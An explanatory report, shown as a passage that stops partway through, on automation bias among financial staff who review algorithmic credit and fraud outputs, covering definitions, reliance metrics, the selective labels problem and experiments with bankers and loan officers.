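# Automation bias in financial decision-making: why staff over-trust AI outputs and how training can counter it

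## What is automation bias, and where do financial staff review algorithmic outputs?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to assume nothing is wrong because the system raised no alert, when other available information shows otherwise. Psychologists first studied it in pilots. In finance it concerns reviewers, the staff who see an algorithm's output and then make or approve the decision. The output may be a risk score (a number or grade that estimates how likely a borrower is to default), a recommendation, an alert or a written summary. Firms keep reviewers partly to catch the algorithm's mistakes, which automation bias can lead them to accept. Whether reviewers in finance behave this way is less clear than one might expect, since several studies of credit professionals found the opposite problem, with staff making too little use of good algorithms.

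### One loan application, from form to decision

Consumer lending in Germany is a well-documented example. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) examined how German banks handle consumer loans of up to about one million euros. They held a round table with 13 experts and then interviewed 19 people, ten of whom worked for lenders.

Applicants start by filling in a form online or with a front-desk adviser at a branch. The adviser's help matters because applicants often make input errors and the online forms leave no room for an explanation. The bank's software then computes an internal rating from the bank's own records, such as income, spending and account history. It also takes an external credit score from a credit bureau, in Germany usually Schufa, which reflects factors such as missed payments, the number of credit cards and current loans. The software combines the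 two into an estimate of creditworthiness and uses it to make a recommendation, which staff see as a traffic light.

A green light means front-office staff should generally approve the loan, and a red light means they should reject it. When the software reaches no clear answer, the light is yellow and the loan officer brings in a risk analyst, who weighs additional criteria and can decide largely independently of the recommendation.

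This design sends experts the cases where the software is unsure. A clear but wrong recommendation does not reach them unless someone at the front desk notices the error. Accounts of the research differ on what the front desk can then do. Züger and colleagues report that advisers, like risk analysts, have a mandate to override the recommendation. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a plain summary by the Berlin institute that ran the research, describes a narrower role, in which advisers have no authority where the data are clear and decide only in exceptional cases. This difference matters for the study of bias because an adviser who may not override a red light is obeying a rule, and training that adviser to be more sceptical would not change the decision.

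The software in this process applied if-then rules set by the bank's management and used no machine learning, so it was not AI in the usual current sense. Managers said so in the interviews, but some staff who worked closely with the recommendations called the system AI. HIIG adds that adaptive AI is not yet widely used for creditworthiness checks. Automation bias does not depend on the technology, since a badly chosen rule can mislead a reviewer as easily as a badly trained model can. Staff's beliefs about the technology may matter more, and Züger and colleagues include reviewers' understanding of the system among the factors that influence them.

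The interviews also include examples of wrong outputs. One adviser described a couple in which the man had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months, and the payment would easily cover the gap. The form had no place for any of this, so he was rated as having no income, and the recommendation would always be negative. In another case, parents on parental leave asked for a home loan. The adviser did not expect the bank to grant it until a colleague said that the situation was understandable and told him to process it by hand. Both cases depended on soft information, knowledge about a borrower that is hard to put into data fields.

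### The terms, applied to lending

If the adviser in the severance case has the pension letter on the desk but sees a red light and rejects the couple, the adviser has made a commission error, which means acting on a wrong automated recommendation. The letter is essential because it gives the adviser evidence against the output. The rejection would still be a poor decision if the couple had never mentioned the pension, but the adviser would have had no such evidence.

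An omission error occurs when someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose the bank's software also screens payslips for signs of forgery, but does not flag one whose monthly figures do not add up to the yearly total. An adviser who has the payslip in hand and accepts it because no warning appeared has made an omission error. The two errors are hard to tell apart in lending because a green light is both a recommendation to approve and the absence of a warning.

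Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. It is a habit that can continue for months without causing a bad loan. For example, an analyst who has seen several hundred sound ratings in a row may no longer open the documents behind them. The definition sets no fixed amount of checking because it is sensible to check somewhat less when a system is rarely wrong.

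Over-reliance is following wrong outputs that the reviewer could have corrected. Unlike automation bias, which is a tendency, over-reliance describes what reviewers did over a series of cases. For example, a bank that knew which of last year's red lights were mistaken could count how many its advisers followed despite having evidence against them. An adviser with no authority to depart from the light is not over-relying on it, because they could not have corrected it.

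Under-reliance, the opposite failure, means rejecting or discounting correct outputs. In a likely example from the German interviews, an adviser recalled the credit department turning away business customers the adviser considered perfectly sound, because the bank had once had a default in the same sector. If those customers' ratings were favourable and correct, the department under-relied on them. A financial researcher described a lender that will refuse even a consumer loan when a member of staff has a bad gut feeling and everything else looks good. Neither anecdote shows whether the override was a mistake, because an applicant who gets no loan never has the chance to repay it. The same problem largely applies to the interviewed staff who praised their own overrides, so their stories show that overrides happen but don't show that they improve decisions.

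Researchers call this reluctance algorithm aversion when it is general. A loan officer who sets aside every score, even from a model with a better record than the officer's own, shows algorithm aversion, whereas wrongly discounting a single score is one instance of under-reliance. Training aims for appropriate reliance, which means following the output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. In the German process, that would mean approving an ordinary salaried applicant on a green light and overriding the red light for the couple with the severance payment. HIIG warns that staff who have a poor technical understanding of the system may accept its recommendations uncritically or question them too much.

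Published research does not use these terms consistently. In *Trust, automation bias and aversion*, a literature review with credit scoring in mind, Gsenger and Strle (2021) describe automation bias both as an attitude, the belief that machines are more reliable than people, and as a behaviour, the failure to look into information that contradicts a computer's answer. They also link automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice, yet they list omission errors, which arise when the system gives no warning, among the effects of automation bias. Other authors they cite use "misuse" and "disuse" for roughly what this report calls over-reliance and under-reliance. The behavioural sense is more useful for a bank because a reviewer's attitude to an algorithm does not always predict whether they will check its output. Someone who distrusts the algorithm may still click "approve"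 at the end of a long day.

### Origins in the cockpit

The concept comes from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, with colleagues, studied how people work with automated aids in the cockpit, and the distinction between commission and omission errors is part of that line of research. Automation had changed the pilot's job from operating a system to watching one. Gsenger and Strle write that pilots and air traffic controllers may therefore assume everything is fine despite evidence to the contrary, and that they inspect an automated system less closely than one under manual control, so they miss a failure or react to it late. They quote a definition from a later review of this research, which calls automation bias a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning a shortcut that people take instead of looking for themselves.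 The parallel with lending is limited, because a pilot can often check an automated aid against other instruments and learns of a mistake quickly, while a loan officer has no instrument that shows whether a borrower will repay and may wait years to find out.

### Other desks where staff review outputs

Financial staff also review algorithmic outputs outside lending. In fraud and money-laundering control, software scans transactions and raises alerts, and an analyst closes each alert or passes it on for investigation. Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error here. The analyst may close a genuine case because the software ranked it as low risk, or miss something odd in a customer's file because no alert came up. Fraud detection is one of the most common uses of AI in the sector. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run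 with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that 33% of respondents already used AI for fraud detection and another 31% expected to within three years. Only the optimisation of internal processes (41%) and cybersecurity (37%) were more common uses.

Investment advisers may receive a suggested portfolio or risk profile and must judge whether it suits the client. Insurance claims handlers may see a damage estimate or a warning of possible fraud before they decide what to pay. Insurers reported the highest adoption of any group in the 2024 survey, at 95%, though only 19 took part. Respondents also rated how important each use was to their firm, and the uses rated highest were most common in general insurance, risk and compliance, and retail banking. Not all of those uses have a reviewer, but a missed error in these areas is likely to be expensive.

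Staff also review drafts written by language models, such as file summaries, meeting notes and letters to customers. Any statement in a draft may be wrong, and a reviewer accepts it by leaving it unchanged. *AI in UK Financial Services*, a National Law Review account of practice examples that the FCA published in October 2026, describes a firm that used AI to refine its replies to complaints. The firm tried the new wording on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. This was a sensible way to test clarity, but it could not test accuracy, because the consumers did not know what had happened in other people's complaints. Only a member of staff who compares the letter with the file can find a fluent sentence that misstates the case.

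This sort of reviewing is probably growing fastest. According to *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems that UK firms reported in 2026, whereas foundation models (the large general-purpose models that underlie most generative AI) made up 17% of reported uses in 2024. The categories are not identical, but the gap is too large for that difference alone to explain.

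### How many firms use AI, and how much they leave to people

The newest official UK figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey in the series, which the Bank and the FCA published on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Part of that rise may come from changes in which firms answered. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between surveys, and that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector.

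The 2026 survey asked in detail about AI agents, programs that can carry out a task in several steps, and 105 firms answered that part. Firms could report more than one arrangement, so the shares overlap:

| How firms used agents in 2026 | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| To support decisions | 80% |
| To execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| With human approval for certain actions | 22% |
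| With broad autonomy and little human involvement | 2% |

Firms were most cautious about using agents for decisions that directly affect customers and money. According to DIGIT, no more than 9% used agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, or planned to in the coming year.

The 2024 survey remains useful because it counted uses of AI, whereas these 2026 figures count firms. Respondents reported some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of uses. The Bank described 24% "of those" as semi-autonomous, meaning that the system makes a range of decisions on its own but is designed to involve a person in critical or ambiguous cases. If "those" refers to the 55%, semi-autonomous systems made up about 13% of all uses. Fully autonomous decision-making accounted for 2% of uses, which is not comparable with the 2% for autonomous agents in 2026 because the later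 figure is a share of firms.

A commercially sponsored survey suggests a larger role for AI. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports on research by FT Longitude with SAS and Microsoft, both of which sell AI products to banks. Of the 300 banking leaders surveyed in 31 countries, 299 said their banks used AI in credit and risk decisions, and 76% expected AI to make such decisions autonomously at scale by 2031. The UK answers do not contradict this outright, because they cover only agents and look one year ahead. Still, executives' forecasts in a survey that software vendors helped to run are weak evidence of how soon staff will stop reviewing these decisions.

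Official counts of AI may also miss some of the reviewing that staff do. A firm asked about its use of AI might leave out a rule-based traffic light like the German one, although an adviser can defer to it just as readily. The percentages describe how firms have arranged their decisions, so they don't show how staff behave. Two banks could both truthfully report that they use algorithms for decision support, even if advisers at one approve every green light within seconds and advisers at the other read every file.

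## How can over-trust be told apart from justified trust?

The rate at which advisers agree with the software can't distinguish over-trust from justified trust, because it doesn't account for whether each output was right. A bank might find that its advisers agree with the software on 98% of applications. If the software is right on 95% of them, both careful advisers and advisers who never open a file will agree with it nearly all the time.

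Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should. Eight reported how often participants agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often participants changed their answer after seeing its advice. Neither measure shows whether participants were right to agree or to change their answer. Asking staff how much they trust the system doesn't show whether their trust is justified either, since people may express high trust in a system that happens to share their views.

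### Four cases and three reviewers

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, sort decisions into four cases by whether the AI output was right and whether the reviewer followed or overrode it. If the only choices are to approve or reject, overriding a wrong output produces a right decision, and overriding a right output produces a wrong one.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 applications right. One reviewer never overrides it, a second overrides with some skill, and a third overrides just as often but picks the cases at random:

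| | Never overrides | Overrides with skill | Overrides at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right output, followed | 900 | 870 | 819 |
| Right output, overridden | 0 | 30 | 81 |
| Wrong output, overridden | 0 | 60 | 9 |
| Wrong output, followed | 100 | 40 | 91 |
| **Right decisions** | **900** | **930** | **828** |
| Share of wrong outputs followed | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Share of right outputs rejected | 0% | 3.3% | 9% |

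The skilled and the random reviewer both override 90 outputs, or 9%, yet their results differ by 102 decisions. Because nine outputs in ten are right, 90 random overrides will on average spoil 81 right outputs and correct 9 wrong ones. Schoeffer and colleagues give the general formula for a reviewer who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones:

expected accuracy = (share followed × model accuracy) + (share overridden × model error rate)

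Here that is 0.91 × 0.90 + 0.09 × 0.10 = 0.828.

A reviewer's final score is the model's score plus the correct overrides minus the wrong ones. If the model gets 900 of 1,000 outputs right, a reviewer who makes 90 overrides could finish with anywhere from 810 to 990 right decisions, and improves on the model only if more than 45 of those overrides are correct. A reviewer who makes more than 200 overrides must do worse than the model, because even one who corrects all 100 errors will also change more than 100 right outputs to wrong ones.

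The last two rows of the table give the basic measures. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers followed, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right outputs that they rejected. A bank needs both, because a reviewer can get an under-reliance rate of zero by always following the model and an over-reliance rate of zero by never following it.

The denominator of an over-reliance measure matters when comparing studies. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2025) say in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* that the most common experimental measure counts the wrong outputs people follow as a share of all cases. On that measure the skilled reviewer scores 4%. If the model were wrong half the time, the same reviewer would score 20% while still following 40% of its errors.

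Mikhaylova and colleagues also criticise the widely accepted rule that people should follow a system about as often as it is right. A reviewer who overrides 100 of the 1,000 outputs at random obeys this rule exactly but gets 820 right, compared with 900 if they never override.

Combining the two rates into one figure can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Explanations would not have helped a bank that wanted its reviewers to catch more errors, even though the overall figure improved.

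### Did the output change the reviewer's mind?

The skilled reviewer followed 40 wrong outputs. Some of these may have talked the reviewer out of a correct judgement, while others may only have confirmed a mistake the reviewer was going to make anyway. The four cases can't separate these possibilities, so Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, add a step. The reviewer first decides alone, then sees the output and makes a final decision. This gives two measures:

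- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the reviewer was wrong at first and the output was right, the share in which the reviewer switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the reviewer was right at first and the output was wrong, the share in which the reviewer kept the right answer.

Relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Suppose the skilled reviewer, working alone, gets 70 of the model's 100 errors right and 700 of its 900 correct cases right. The reviewer keeps 60 of those 70 right answers after seeing the model's output, so relative self-reliance is 0.86. On the 200 applications where only the model was right, the reviewer switches to its answer 170 times, so relative AI reliance is 0.85. The reviewer follows 40 wrong outputs in total, but switches from a right answer in only 10 of those cases.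 In the other 30, the reviewer's own answer was already wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues leave those 30 out because nobody can observe whether the reviewer relied on the model when the two agreed from the start. They add that it makes an ethical difference whether the AI convinced someone of a wrong answer or the person could not have solved the case alone. But excluding the 30 means the measures miss one kind of automation bias, in which a reviewer makes a mistake and might have reread the file if no green light had appeared.

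The two numbers can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw example-based explanations had higher relative AI reliance than those who saw feature-based explanations, but lower relative self-reliance than those who saw no explanation. They accepted more good advice but also more bad advice, so whether such explanations are worth having depends on how often the model is wrong.

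When the output is a number, such as a probability of default, researchers can measure how far the reviewer moves towards it. This is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a loan officer first puts the risk at 10%, sees a score of 20% and settles on 16%, the officer has moved 6 of the 10 points towards the score, which is a weight of 0.6. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the score, and a weight of 1 means the officer adopted it. The formula gives no answer when the first estimate equals the score. It also measures only how much the score influenced the officer. A weight of 0.6 is too low if the score is far more accurate than the officer and too high if it is much less accurate.

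All these measures need a judgement made before the person sees the AI's recommendation. Such a judgement is rarely available in live lending. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many real settings people see the recommendation and the case together, and that people asked to decide first may anchor on their own guess. Yet 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this two-step method. Recording a first judgement is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can accept an output, so measuring over-reliance this way may reduce it.

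### The ideal Bayesian reviewer

To say how much weight a score deserves, researchers compare the reviewer with an ideal Bayesian decision-maker, who weighs each piece of evidence by how informative it is. Mikhaylova and colleagues write the rule for an AI output in terms of its recall (the share of true cases it flags) and its false positive rate (the share of other cases it flags by mistake). For a red light in lending, it reads:

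P(default | red light) = recall × P(default) ÷ [recall × P(default) + false positive rate × P(no default)]

Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants would default. The software gives a red light to 80% of those 50 (40 people) and to 10% of the other 950 (95 people). Of the 135 people with red lights, 40 would default, or about 30%. A reviewer who hears that the software "catches 80% of defaulters" may take 80% as the applicant's risk. Mikhaylova and colleagues suggest that many cases of over-reliance are errors of this sort, known as base rate neglect, but they have not tested this theory.

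The ideal reviewer then reads the file. Suppose it contains a letter confirming a pension, as in the German severance case, and that among people with red lights, those who would repay are ten times as likely to have such a letter as those who would default. The odds of default fall from 40:95 to 4:95, a probability of about 4%. If the file contained only income figures that the score had already used, it would add almost nothing, and the reviewer would stay close to the score.

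Under this standard, whether a decision is sound depends on the evidence available at the time. Approving an applicant with a 4% risk of default may be sound even if that applicant later defaults. Overriding a red light because someone seemed pleasant is a mistake if pleasantness doesn't predict repayment, even if the loan turns out well. The standard also allows for errors that nobody could catch. Schemmer and colleagues separate systematic errors, which a person may learn to spot, from random ones, which have no pattern. If all the errors were random, the best policy would be to follow whichever was more accurate on average, the model or the reviewer.

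*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the ideal reviewer to score experiments. It defines reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when their first judgement differs from its recommendation. The skilled reviewer disagreed with the model on 270 applications (70 where only the reviewer was right and 200 where only the model was) and followed it on 180, so the reliance level is 67%. The paper defines over-reliance as a level above that of the ideal reviewer, who sees the same evidence and picks whichever side has the higher expected payoff in each disagreement.

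Guo and colleagues then measure how many correct decisions the reviewer's mistakes lost. The baseline is the better of two simple policies, always following the model or never following it, and here it gets 900 decisions right. Say the ideal reviewer would get 950. The skilled reviewer got 930, gaining 30 of the 50 possible extra correct decisions. To explain the missing 20, they calculate the best possible score for someone who follows the model as often as the reviewer did. If that score is 945, the reviewer lost 5 correct decisions by following the model too often or too rarely overall, which they call reliance loss. The other 15 are discrimination loss, which comes from following the model in the wrong cases.

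Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Participants followed the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, which fits the original conclusion that they over-relied on it. But this excess reduced their performance very little compared with accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. A general warning to trust the AI less would therefore probably have recovered only a small part of the loss.

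Guo and colleagues measure these losses in payoffs, which matters in lending because the two kinds of wrong decision don't cost the same. The skilled reviewer's 60 correct overrides might have rescued good applicants the model had marked for rejection, while the 30 wrong ones approved people who later defaulted. If one default wipes out the profit on ten good loans, the reviewer gained the profit on 60 loans and lost the profit on 300. The bank would have been better off with the reviewer who never overrides, even though that reviewer is less accurate.

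### What a bank's own records can't show

Every measure except the weight of advice depends on knowing which outputs were right. In lending, finding that out may take years. By then the bank may have changed its software, and a recession may have caused defaults that nobody could have predicted from the loan file.

For many applicants the answer never comes:

| Output | Reviewer's decision | What the bank later learns |
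|---|---|---|
| Green light | Approves | Whether the borrower repays |
| Green light | Rejects | Nothing |
| Red light | Rejects | Nothing |
| Red light | Approves | Whether the borrower repays |

In the selective labels problem, the decisions under study determine which outcomes anyone can observe. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it as a graduate student while consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning in microlending. When the system would have rejected an applicant the loan officers had approved, he could check its decision against the company's repayment data. When it would have approved someone the officers had turned down, he had no repayment data to check because no loan had been made.

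This means a bank sees only one of the two kinds of commission error. When an adviser wrongly follows a green light, the error eventually shows up as a default, but when an adviser wrongly follows a red light, as with the couple with the severance payment, it never shows up. The bank can't calculate the over-reliance rate because it doesn't know how many of its red lights were wrong.

Evaluators can fill in missing repayment outcomes by assuming that rejected applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same recorded data, but only if officers did not act on information outside that data. If an officer rejected people who gave implausible explanations, for example, that group is riskier than its recorded data suggest. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that evaluations are misleading if they ignore such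 private information, including what applicants use to decide whether to accept a loan offer. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers only by assuming, in effect, that the missing outcomes are random after accounting for the recorded data. That assumption fails for reviewers who make good use of unrecorded information, and these are the reviewers a bank most wants to identify.

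A randomised trial avoids part of the problem. In the design in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), people decide every case, but only some cases come with an AI recommendation. Suppose a bank randomly assigns 1,000 applications to each condition. With the AI, officers approve 800 applicants, of whom 40 default. Without it, they approve 780, of whom 50 default. Nobody knows how many applicants would default if approved, but randomisation makes the number about the same in both groups. Officers with the AI must therefore have rejected about 10 more of these applicants, and they approved 30 more people who repaid.

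The trial shows whether the AI improved decisions overall. It doesn't show which wrong outputs the officers followed, and, as D'Amour explains, nobody can observe what an officer would have decided on the same application without the AI. The trial can give only a range, from worst case to best case, for how the AI would have performed alone, because outcomes are missing for people whom the AI would have approved but the officers rejected. The bank still has to wait to see whether the loans are repaid.

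### Experiments with known outcomes

Researchers avoid both obstacles by using examples whose answers they already know, such as old loans that borrowers have repaid or defaulted on. They can then fill in all four cases on the day of the experiment. Old loans don't fully remove selection, because an earlier officer approved each one, so the applicants most likely to have suffered from a wrong recommendation to reject are still missing. A bank can do something similar by placing seeded errors, which are files with a known wrong output, among a reviewer's ordinary work.

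Most laboratory studies also differ greatly from lending work. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Schemmer and colleagues recruited 200 people online to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and paid them a fixed fee plus 12 cents for each correct answer. Each review had a clear answer because researchers already knew which ones crowd workers had invented. Unlike loan officers, participants had no borrower to question and would not have to account for a bad loan a year later.

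The error rate is a less obvious difference. The AI that Schemmer and colleagues used was 86% accurate, but they chose the reviews so that half of its advice would be wrong, which gave them enough errors to study. Overriding advice at random corrects as many errors as it creates, on average, when a model is right half the time, but it creates far more than it corrects when the model is right 90% of the time.

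Behaviour that looks helpful in such an experiment could therefore do harm in a bank. For example, participants who followed 40% of wrong outputs and rejected 20% of right ones would get 70% of cases right when half the outputs were wrong, compared with 50% for the model alone. If they behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, they would get 78% right, 12 points below the model alone. Their behaviour might change, though, because reviewers who rarely meet an error may stop looking for one. They would then reject fewer right outputs but also catch fewer wrong ones.

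## Do credit professionals over-trust algorithmic scores?

Studies mostly find that credit professionals often depart from algorithmic advice. Doing so cost them money in one large experiment, but in several studies of real lending it helped when staff had information the system lacked. Over-trust also appears, but in narrower forms than staff approving whatever the system recommends. Most laboratory experiments use novices, whereas the participants in these studies were professionals, most of them deciding on real credit.

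### Professional lenders who ignored better advice

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, 705 from banking and 706 from human resources (HR). The bankers chose whom to lend to, and the HR staff chose whom to hire for an arithmetic task.

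The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to serve as borrowers with known repayments. Each person said how much they would repay if a banker lent them 100 points, worth €4.30, and they invested the points and ended up with 300. They could repay anything from 0 to 300 points, and on average chose to repay 108.

The researchers used these answers to train two models to predict which borrowers would repay the most. The generic model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. It favoured men strongly and Germans slightly, so the researchers also call it discriminatory. The fair model left out gender and nationality.

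Each banker then saw 12 pairs of borrowers and picked one from each pair. Some decided without a model's help, while others also saw one model's grades for each characteristic and for the borrower overall. The researchers told these bankers which model they had, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The bankers' pay depended on how much one of their chosen borrowers repaid.

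| Banking participants only | No AI | Fair AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of bankers | 225 | 239 | 241 |
| Average repayment from borrowers they chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Average repayment from borrowers the AI recommended | n/a | 114.9 | 119.8 |

Bankers who saw the discriminatory AI's grades made an average profit of 9.8 points on each loan of 100, but would have made 19.8 if they had always followed the AI. Those who saw the fair AI's grades made 7.2 points and would have made 14.9. Although following either AI would have roughly doubled their profit, bankers who had one earned about the same as those who had none. Bankers without an AI did no better than if they had picked borrowers at random.

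These averages don't separate right recommendations from wrong ones, so they don't give an under-reliance rate. They do show that the bankers lost more than they gained by departing from the AI's recommendations.

Bankers and HR staff, taken together, chose the AI's preferred candidate only about 55% of the time, even when the AI graded that candidate two steps above the other. Choosing at random would match the AI's preference 50% of the time. Following the AI in one pair out of ten and choosing at random in the rest would give 55%.

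The bankers had some reason to be wary. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, interviewees complained that they had no feedback on their own results or the AI's. Without that feedback, a banker could not have known that the model was worth following. Interviewees also doubted that an AI could judge soft qualities, such as how well someone interviews. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overestimated how well the models would work on new people, because they did not keep a separate test set.

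The task was also far from ordinary lending. The investment always tripled the loan, so every borrower could afford to repay, and the bankers were predicting how generous each person would be. They had no documents to read and could not ask questions. A credit officer's experience may be of little use in such a game, but it might justify an override when there is a real loan file to read. The experiment is therefore better evidence that professionals don't automatically defer to a grade on a screen than evidence of how good their overrides are at work.

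Bankers also reported relying on the AI less than HR staff did. On a four-point scale, with higher scores meaning more reliance, German bankers averaged 2.6 and Italian bankers 2.5, compared with 2.9 and 2.8 in HR. But participants who reported relying on the AI were no more likely to follow its recommendations, so a bank would learn little from asking its own staff the same question.

### How an AI that people often reject can still sway them

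Participants often rejected the AI's advice, but their choices still shifted in the direction of its discrimination. Without an AI, bankers and HR staff together slightly favoured women. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference paper on the experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that this preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the discriminatory one. The discriminatory AI also shifted choices against Italians. Yet the paper concludes that participants showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

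The two findings are compatible because a small influence adds up when most recommendations favor the same group. Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain a man and a woman, and participants without an AI would choose the woman in 520 (52%). Now an AI recommends the man in 800 pairs and the woman in 200. If each recommendation shifts their choices by only five percentage points, participants choose the woman in 47% of the 800 pairs and 57% of the 200, or 490 pairs in total. They now choose men slightly more often than women, even though they agree with the AI in only 538 pairs, barely more than chance.

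Whether this shift counts as automation bias depends on what makes a recommendation wrong. The discriminatory AI predicted repayment better, so a banker who followed it may have earned more. If accuracy about repayment is the standard, participants relied on it too little. But its use of gender and nationality was a fault by the standard of equal treatment, and participants didn't filter it out even though the researchers had disclosed it. An employer that keeps reviewers to prevent discrimination would have failed to prevent it with these participants, even though they were generally sceptical.

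The evidence is firmer for nationality than for gender. In the fuller analysis, the AI's grades for nationality clearly pushed choices towards Germans, while its grades for gender had only a marginal effect. These results combine bankers and HR staff, so they don't show how much the AI swayed bankers alone. Without an AI, bankers did not discriminate by gender or nationality, and they put more weight on income than HR staff did.

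The conference paper also reports selective adherence, which means following an output mainly when it agrees with one's existing beliefs. It concludes that participants followed the discriminatory AI more often when its preferences matched their own. The evidence for this is thin, because participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with an AI as without one, and the full report contradicts itself on whether the AI influenced Germans or Italians more.

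Overseers followed the AI only slightly more often than chance, whether or not its designers had programmed it for fairness. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a news article from the Commission, correctly reports that they were just as likely to follow either kind of AI. It doesn't mention how close to chance the rate was, so readers who know only this official summary could easily mistake the result for blind trust.

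### A few good overrides and many bad ones

The bankers' independence would have helped if they had been able to tell which recommendations were wrong. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) studied this ability in a field experiment on microloans, in which evaluators judged applications together with an algorithm. The four conditions varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. The joint decisions were better than those of either the evaluators or the algorithm alone, by an amount that differed across the conditions.

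In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an ASU News interview, Lu explains that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that following it was usually sensible. The improvement came from evaluators correcting specific errors in a fairly small set of cases. Evaluators who disagreed with it too much made decisions worse.

We would expect this pattern if people begin with the cases where they have the best evidence. Suppose an algorithm gets 950 of 1,000 applications right. An evaluator overrides the 20 outputs that look most suspicious and is right about 15 of them, which raises the total to 960. Encouraged, the evaluator overrides another 100 on weaker evidence and is right about 20. The total drops to 900, which is 50 fewer than the algorithm got right alone.

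Wang and colleagues found that evaluators made better choices when the algorithm's output was contradictory. Lu describes cases in which the factors highlighted by the algorithm were inconsistent with each other or with the application. For example, a system might list a steady income and a clean repayment record among its main reasons for recommending rejection. An evaluator can notice this without having more information about the applicant than the algorithm has.

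When evaluators and the algorithm simply made decisions in different ways, they disagreed more, but their joint decisions did not improve. By this standard, a visible inconsistency would be a good reason for a loan officer to override a score, but a belief that experience counts for more than the score would not.

Lu reports that disclosing the algorithm's rationale hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed with its outputs, but made their overrides more accurate. In Guo and colleagues' terms, this looks like a reduction in discrimination loss, with little change in overall reliance. It also implies modest over-reliance among evaluators who could not see the rationale, since they presumably accepted some wrong outputs that they would otherwise have caught. Creditworthy applicants benefited most, because evaluators and the algorithm together wrongly rejected fewer of them, without a significant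 increase in loans to people who later defaulted.

The experiment varied the information and the disclosure. ASU News introduces the study as evidence that loan officers did better when "encouraged to critically evaluate" recommendations, but the experiment did not test encouragement. It therefore can't show that training staff or urging them to be sceptical would help. Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* likewise varied explanations and the amount of information at an Asian microloan company.

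### Loan officers who overruled the AI on most loans

A lender in Zhejiang, China, let an AI decide on all its small business loans from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought loan officers back to make the final decisions. A new cap on interest rates had made it harder to charge risky borrowers more, and the lender wanted to reach a wider range of small businesses, for which soft information presumably matters more. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses 18,490 loans that 24 officers at this lender approved in 2024.

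The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend approval or rejection, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company then assigns the application to an officer at random. The officer talks online for about 30 minutes with the borrower and the employee who took the application, then makes the final decision.

These officers did not defer to the AI. It had recommended rejection for about 61% of the loans in the sample, all of which they approved, and their terms were much more generous:

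| Average terms | Recommended by the AI | Set by the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Credit line | CNY 126,947 | CNY 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |

To find out whether the changes helped, Chen and colleagues compared each loan's profit with an estimate of what it would have been if the company had followed the AI. The officers' decisions earned an average of CNY 13,153 per loan, about 9% more than the estimated CNY 12,109 for the AI's.

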